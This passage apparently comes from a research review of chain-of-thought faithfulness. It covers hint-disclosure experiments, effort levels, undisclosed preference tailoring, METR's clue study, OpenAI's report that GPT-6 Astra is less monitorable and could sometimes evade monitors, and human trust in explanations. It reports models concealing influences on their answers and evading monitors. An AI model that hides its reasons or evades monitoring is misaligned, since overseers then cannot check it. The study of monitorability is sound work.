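2. Ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches

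*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so longer reasoning was not a sign of a more faithful explanation. But this is a correlation, as the experiment did not vary how long the models reasoned. A model might write more because the question is hard, or because the hinted answer is wrong and difficult to justify. In either case, raising the effort level would not necessarily make the reasoning less faithful.

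*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. It tests this by generating several responses and checking whether any of them mentions the hint, a measure that works like pass@k. If a model mentions the hint in 30% of its responses, and the responses are independent, the chance that at least one of five mentions it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. That would show that the model is able to report the hint, but a user who reads one response would still see no mention of it 70% of the time.

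### Twelve models in 2026

Young repeated the hint experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and six types of hint. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switches overall. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic experiment. Young's hints were more explicit, Claude Sonnet 4 applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the host may have updated the model, so the higher rate doesn't show that the model's explanations became more faithful.

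Young also scored the same responses with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The next table compares the two methods on the five hints that consisted of added text.

| Hint | Switches | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
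| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the keyword search and Claude Sonnet 4 produced disclosure rates 43 percentage points apart on the same responses. The keyword search counted any reference to the professor's belief, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disclosure was defined.

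Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, which may also lower the disclosure rate in the first row. Young's sixth hint only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and it produced 186 switches. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row were random, and none of those responses mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate for the remaining switches would be about 50%.

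Young found no consistent link between reasoning length and disclosure across the models. The median reasoning text was 951 tokens for gpt-oss-120b and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B-Think, yet gpt-oss-120b had the higher disclosure rate (84.9% against 56.9%). These models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show how longer reasoning would affect disclosure in any one of them.

### Changing the effort level

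To test whether more reasoning makes an explanation more faithful, researchers have to vary the effort level of a single model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test as part of a study of 15 open-weight models. Each prompt asked for a response on some issue and included signs of a person's preferences. In one scenario, a county board was voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt showed whether the person was liberal or conservative.

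One AI judge read the answer and decided whether it followed the preference. Another run of the same judge read the reasoning and decided whether it stated an intention to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking for a mention, because a model can note that someone is conservative without recording a decision to write a conservative answer. The researchers then calculated how often tailoring went unrecorded:

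unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning states the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference, and the decision to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) are tailored with no record of that decision in the reasoning.

The preference appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and in either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, which made four conditions. The table shows how unrecorded tailoring changed when three of the models ran at a higher setting.

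| Model | Change of setting | Increase in reasoning length | Change in unrecorded tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | medium → high | About 6 times | Down 4.9 to 11.7 points in all four conditions |
| Inkling | 0.70 → 0.99 | Up to 2.7 times | Down 3.5 points in one condition, no clear change in three |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high → max | Up to 1.5 times | No clear change |

The gpt-oss-120b result is the best evidence here that more reasoning can make an explanation more faithful. The model's answers followed the preference about as often at every effort level, so nearly all the improvement came from the model stating that decision more often in its reasoning. Tailoring that the reasoning didn't mention also fell from low to medium effort, but this is less surprising because the model may write little or no reasoning at low effort.

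A longer text also gives the judge more chances to find a phrase that counts as disclosure. Gema and colleagues couldn't tell whether the longer reasoning contained more real disclosure, more stock phrases about the user's preferences, or simply more text to score.

The flat results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Inkling are hard to compare with this because their reasoning grew much less. A wider range of settings might have produced a clearer effect. DeepSeek V4 Flash fell in between. At max effort, its unrecorded tailoring dropped by 5.5 to 7.6 points when the preference was in the user's message, with smaller and less certain changes when the preference came from a tool. The GLM 5.2 results don't test the idea, since changing the effort setting left the length of its reasoning almost unchanged.

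At every effort level, the models with adjustable effort stated their decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when the user supplied it. This matters for agents because they learn much of what they know about a person by opening files and messages.

The study also tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helped an observer detect answers tailored to a preference, but it did not compare effort levels. GPT-5.6 Luna read the models' answers with and without their reasoning and rated from 0 to 100 how much each answer had been tailored. The researchers scored these ratings by how often a tailored answer was rated higher than an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 with the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.019 and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. For GPT-4o-mini, an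 older and weaker model, the score rose by 0.020 to 0.027 in every condition.

The small gains suggest that Luna could already infer most of what it needed from the answer. Li and colleagues found a similar result in a second experiment. A monitor correctly picked out the answers that a hint had changed, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. A test of monitorability therefore needs a comparison without the reasoning. Otherwise, the test may credit the reasoning with information that was already in the answer.

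### When the model needs the text

METR's study offers a reason why longer reasoning doesn't always reveal more. A model can follow a simple hint, such as an expert's opinion, without writing anything about it. But if the hint takes several steps to work out, the model has to do that work in its reasoning, where an observer can see it.

METR tested models from 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, on mathematics problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts. Each prompt also contained one of 131 clues to the answer. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others hid it in a calculation or a brainteaser. A model that solved the problem had almost certainly used the clue. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without written reasoning.

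In 21,272 responses, the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing out its reasoning. The model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. The Anthropic experiment used a stricter standard, which required the model to acknowledge the clue. By that standard, the same models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues, because they often showed the work without explaining where it came from.

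METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problems, reasoning and answers, but not the clues, and had it decide in which responses the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of them, and did about as well on the simplest clues. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the responses in which the model had solved the problem honestly. Even at that error rate, most flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. For example, if the model used a clue in 100 of 100,000 responses, o3 would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others.

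On this account, the effect of an effort level depends on the task. When a task is hard enough to need written steps, they are likely to appear even in fairly short reasoning, but a model can reason for thousands of tokens without mentioning a simple influence on its answer. The preferences in the study by Gema and colleagues may be simple in this way, because writing for a conservative reader doesn't require a long calculation. A model wouldn't need to disclose such a preference to act on it, so disclosure would be more of a habit, which could explain why it varied so much between models.

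*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a model may need its reasoning to reach the right answer and still write an incorrect derivation.

### GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) introduced tests that track monitorability across models and during training. According to *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, the main finding of the OpenAI paper was that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

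When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as substantial and finds it "across most output token lengths".

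Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability even when the two models produced similar amounts of text, so writing less doesn't fully explain its lower score. A higher effort level could still make Astra more monitorable than it is at low effort, but more reasoning evidently doesn't make up for the difference between the models.

OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when instructed to, a risk it thinks may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. So although Astra's less informative reasoning made its behaviour harder to check, it didn't mean worse behaviour. OpenAI called for ways to check models without relying on their reasoning text.

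### What a summary leaves out

OpenAI's monitors can read Astra's raw reasoning, while customers see at most a summary. Even if higher effort makes the raw reasoning more faithful, customers benefit only if the summary keeps the relevant part.

A user who sees no reasoning is unlikely to learn about a hint. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers separately for words associated with each hint. On average, the reasoning contained them in about 87.5% of cases and the answer in 28.6%. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and zero. A keyword match is weaker evidence than a clear acknowledgement, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

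Summaries fall somewhere between the two, and evidence about them is thin. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports one comparison in which Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning and some missed its substance. Li and colleagues argue that a summary can make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, and can remove doubts, changes of direction and corrections, which would help a reader judge how reliable the answer is. They leave testing these claims to future work.

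Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared how well summaries and fuller reasoning help a reader predict whether an answer is correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that the benefit of each varied substantially with the reader's ability and with whether the reader could see the original prompt. It also warns that a reader may do well on such a test by judging how hard the question looks, without finding any error in the reasoning.

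A gain like gpt-oss-120b's could easily be lost in a summary. At high effort, the model's reasoning is about six times as long as at medium, and only one sentence records its decision to tailor the answer. If the summary keeps only the main argument, the user may never see that sentence.

### Whether readers notice mistakes

Showing people more reasoning helps them only if they can use it to tell good answers from bad ones. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether high-school graduates could do this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the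 five conditions had 25 participants.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Raw reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that raw reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support this only for correct answers. People who saw the raw reasoning accepted more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and accepted wrong answers at almost exactly the same rate. As a result, 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong, compared with 47.3% for people who saw only the answer.

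The summary did slightly better than the raw reasoning on wrong answers and worse on correct ones. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the margin of error is around plus or minus 10 points. The three-point difference on wrong answers could easily be chance. All the reasoning also came from one model at one setting, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust an answer more when the reasoning is longer.

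Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the raw reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but their judgements were right less often when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). They may have mistaken convincing reasoning for correct reasoning, or they may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer.

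In the sample, the explanation with arguments on both sides was the only one that both raised acceptance of correct answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Those differences, about seven points each, are also within the margin of error. A second model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after seeing R1's answer, so they were not meant to report how R1 had reached it. An explanation can help a reader find an error without faithfully describing the model's reasoning.
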